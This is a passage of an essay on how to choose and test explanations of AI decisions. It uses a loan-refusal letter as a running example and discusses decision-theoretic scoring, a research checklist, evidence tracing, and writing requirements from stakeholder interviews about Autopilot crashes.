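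Learning can also pass, because a team can score beliefs instead of actions, using a proper scoring rule. Such a rule scores stated probabilities so that people do best on average by reporting what they really think. The lender could ask applicants how likely they would be to get the loan after a raise to $55,000, then score their answers against the model's output. A good letter would raise the average score.

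A team may also disagree about the payoffs. For instance, doctors weigh a missed disease differently in younger and older patients. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for every possible threshold, the level of risk at which the decision maker would switch from one action to the other. If one explanation does at least as well as another at every threshold, the team can prefer it without agreeing on the payoffs.

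For a single explanation, they propose reporting the lowest value across all thresholds. This seems too strict. In the biopsy example, the features help any doctor whose threshold is between 10% and 70%. But a doctor who would biopsy at a 5% risk would biopsy both groups anyway and gains nothing from telling them apart. The lowest value is therefore zero. A team would have to limit the calculation to thresholds that real doctors might have.

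Some purposes of explanation still don't fit this approach. An applicant who thinks it unfair to count years in the current job may know every relevant fact, and no outcome in the lender's data will show whether they are right. An applicant who can do nothing about a refusal may still be owed the reasons, even though this approach assigns zero value to an explanation that changes no decision.

I would not count this as a refutation, only as a limit on what the score is for.

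The law, or plain decency, can require that the applicant get a true and readable letter. The lender can then use the scores to choose among the letters that meet this requirement.

A more worrying problem is that a lender could precisely measure the wrong thing. If its utility function rewarded fewer complaints, the method would select the most soothing letter. When the purpose is explicit, outsiders can at least see this and object.

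### A checklist and the case against it

Moshkovitz and colleagues, whose survey found practitioners unsure how to choose or check explanations, offer a checklist for research papers on explanation methods. It has five questions:

1. Does the paper define its goal precisely, with a use and an audience in mind?
2. Could an experiment refute its main claim?
3. Does it test faithfulness in a way that suits the goal?
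4. Does it describe a concrete real-world use?
5. Does it test the method with people in the intended setting?

Research on counterfactuals does well on the first question because "the smallest feasible change that alters the prediction" is a definition someone can check. Papers that offer "human-understandable concepts" without defining what a concept is do badly.

The third question is hard to answer because researchers test the faithfulness of image heatmaps in different ways, such as scrambling the model, altering the image or retraining without the highlighted parts, and a method can pass one test and fail another. Researchers therefore have to name the behaviour their explanation is supposed to match. Moshkovitz and colleagues also allow that faithfulness may not matter when someone only wants to know whether to rely on a particular answer.

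For the fifth question, they accept an automated measure when a user study isn't possible, if an earlier study showed that the measure tracks how well people do a particular task. Suppose the lender found that applicants spotted more errors when letters named fewer factors. It could then screen new drafts by counting factors, as long as the letters had the same purpose. This is stricter than the usual practice of assuming that short or stable explanations are better for everyone.

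The paper answers three arguments for carrying on with new methods instead:

- Existing methods may be too flawed to build foundations on. The authors reply that they don't mean theorems about today's methods. They mean clear goals and tests that future methods would have to meet.
- Quick experiments may help practitioners sooner. The authors accept that this can happen, but think clear principles would save more effort in the long run by keeping people out of dead ends.
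- Theory may follow practice, as it has in deep learning. The authors reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, since anyone could see predictions getting more accurate, and explanation research has nothing similar.

The last reply is the strongest, but it also shows what could weaken the authors' position. If researchers routinely measured how explanations affect behaviour on shared tasks, they would have the signal they need, and trial and error might then work as well as it did for deep learning. Good tests might provide most of the foundations the field needs.

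The checklist requires a purpose, a refutable claim and a test in use, and in that sense it meets those three demands. But it doesn't show which explanation a lender should try. The closest guidance is a remark elsewhere in the paper that auditors may need explanations that are stable under small changes, while a developer looking for a bug may care more about speed.

### Tracing each sentence to its evidence

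An explanation usually contains several claims, and a reader can't tell which ones anybody has checked. In *GFGE* (General Framework for Generating Explanations), Zhong (2026) proposes recording each claim's source, the operation that produced it, the earlier claims it relies on, and its scope, assumptions and limitations. The framework divides the work into five roles: interpreting the data, reading the model, recording its outputs, running any further analysis, and putting the results into words for a particular audience.

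Take the sentence "A raise to $55,000 in your current job would have been enough." Behind it are four claims:

| Claim | Role | Source | Assumption or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income can change while years in the job stay at three | Interpreting the data | The application and the lender's knowledge of employment | The applicant stays with the same employer |
| Each extra $10,000 adds two points | Reading the model | The formula | The lender keeps the formula |
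| $55,000 is the lowest income that reaches 8 | Further analysis | A search over incomes | The other inputs stay the same |
| At $55,000 the score is 8 | Recording outputs | A rerun of the formula | None beyond those above |

The person who writes the letter may select and reword these claims but may not add to them. Adding "so you should ask for a raise", for example, would imply that a raise was realistic, which nothing in the table supports. Zhong would have the team mark the gap as unresolved instead of filling it with a confident sentence. The same rule applies when a language model does the writing, which makes the scheme useful for chatbots, since they easily add plausible claims.

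The record makes an explanation easier to refute, because a critic can go straight to the weakest claim, but it doesn't make the explanation true. A claim can have a perfect record and still rest on a surrogate model that misdescribes the real one. Zhong acknowledges this, and also that the scheme has had little testing. Zhong alone applied it to three outside methods, chosen for their variety. No second coder tested whether others would fill in the records the same way, and there was no study with users.

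The scheme also starts from a question, an audience and a context that somebody else has supplied.

### From context to written requirements

Patel (2026), in *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs*, a doctoral thesis, tries to supply them. The method has six tasks:

1. Identify and recruit the people who need explanations.
2. Ask them what they want to know, and sort their questions by type and by the AI action each one concerns.
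3. Turn the questions into detailed requirements.
4. Look for existing explanation methods that could meet the requirements.
5. Show people the resulting explanations and ask whether they are adequate.
6. If they aren't, write requirements for a new or modified method.

Patel tried the first four on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles. On average, Autopilot had handed back control less than a second before impact. The 26 people interviewed included drivers, pedestrians, lawyers, first responders, engineers and AI developers. Seventeen asked why the system had disengaged, and 15 of them wanted to know why it had done so that late. Four asked why it hadn't braked or steered away. A first responder pointed out that fire engines park across the lanes at 45 degrees, and wondered whether the system could recognise them at that angle.

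For one engineer, the requirements included explaining why the car failed to recognise emergency vehicles as opposed to other vehicles, and why it hit these obstacles after avoiding many others. These contrasts affected which methods Patel found suitable. LIME and similar methods can highlight the parts of a camera image that influenced the system, but the engineer still has to guess why a fire engine is different from a car. Patel suggests adding a method that retrieves past scenes in which the system did recognise an emergency vehicle, so the engineer can compare them with the failure.

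Of these proposals, this one comes closest to a rule for choosing an explanation based on context, and readers can inspect its steps. The final match still depends on judgement, and Patel says only that the methods might suffice. The sorting was also unreliable, as Patel often found that one question fitted several of the categories for contrasts. Patel concluded that developers should concentrate on writing down exactly what happened and what the person had expected instead.

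Nobody has tested the remaining tasks. Patel had no access to Autopilot's models, so the interviewees never saw an explanation, and no developers have tried the method. Another weakness is that the plan for the fifth task lets the people who receive an explanation decide whether it is adequate. The experiments on trust showed that people can be content with an explanation that leads them to accept mistakes.

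Another problem, also familiar from Daimler Truck, is that Patel's requirements specify that a method "shall provide" answers to certain questions but not how to check whether it has. Software engineers have started working on this step. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) lists ten properties that a written requirement should have once a team has identified a need. One is verifiability, which means that an objective test can show whether the system meets the requirement. Another is completeness, which means stating who or what acts, what triggers the action, what the system does and what should result. A third is singularity, which means that each requirement contains only one demand. By that standard, a requirement that nine out of ten applicants can name the main factor and know how to report a mistake should be split in two, since a letter could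 meet one part and fail the other.

The researchers left out correctness, although the practitioners they surveyed ranked it among the most important properties. They argue that nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a requirement matches what users need. That is fair, but it means a lender could write a requirement that meets all the remaining criteria and still calls for a useless explanation.

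A tool based on the ten properties uses a language model to draft and check requirements. Six practitioners took an average of 1 minute 51 seconds to write a requirement by hand and 1 minute 25 seconds with the tool. Eighteen developers who rated the results saw no significant difference in quality. Practice may explain some or all of the time saved, since everyone wrote by hand first. Both versions followed the guideline, so the study can't show whether the guideline itself helps. The tool also let some bad requirements through. One was for explanations that would make a maths app's interface easier to understand, but it didn't specify which parts were confusing or how to test the result.

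Obaidi and colleagues list three responses to a confused user: replying directly, adding an explanation inside the app, and changing the system so that the question no longer comes up. The third deserves wider use. For example, if many refused applicants ask where a missed payment came from, the lender could let people check their records before they apply.

Requirements can also depend on one another or conflict. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), which uses traffic management as its case study, treats a system's ability to explain itself as dependent on other supporting requirements. *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022), a review, notes that explainability can conflict with security, cost and precision, and describes a proposal to map such goals in a graph so that designers can reduce the conflicts. Such a graph could record the conflict over publishing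 the lender's formula, but someone would still have to resolve it.

### Who sets the weights?

Set against the five requirements, the proposals cover different ground:

| Proposal | Purpose | Claim that could prove false | Context to choice | Trade-offs | Test in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Yes, as a decision task | Yes, a predicted gain | Partly, by scoring the candidates for one task | Yes, once someone sets the payoffs | Yes, a randomised trial |
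| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Asks for one | Asks for one | Barely | Asks researchers to manage them | Asks for one |
| Zhong | Takes it as given | Yes, claim by claim | No | No | No |
| Patel | Yes, from interviews | Partly | Yes, but with much judgement | Points to general tools, such as decision matrices | Planned but not tried |
| Obaidi and colleagues | Takes it as given | Yes, a testable requirement | No | No | Sets criteria for one |

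A lender could combine these approaches fairly naturally by interviewing people as Patel did, turning their questions into testable requirements, recording the evidence behind each sentence of the letter, and measuring whether the letter improved applicants' decisions. Nobody has yet tried this combination.

The lender would still lack a rule for choosing an explanation. The decision-theoretic framework can compare two letters only after someone has thought of both, and the comparison holds for only one task. To develop a rule for what to try first, researchers would need many such comparisons from different settings, made in the same way so that they could look for patterns, and hardly any exist.

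Trade-offs between people are harder still, because each person has a different decision task and a different score. Suppose that, on some common scale, a detailed letter is worth 1.0 to applicants and causes the lender a loss of 0.4 through extra fraud, while a shorter letter is worth 0.6 and causes a loss of 0.1. If both sides count equally, the detailed letter has the higher net value, 0.6 to 0.5. If the lender's losses count double, the shorter letter does, 0.4 to 0.2. The arithmetic can't determine the right weights, and the people who choose them will usually work for the lender.
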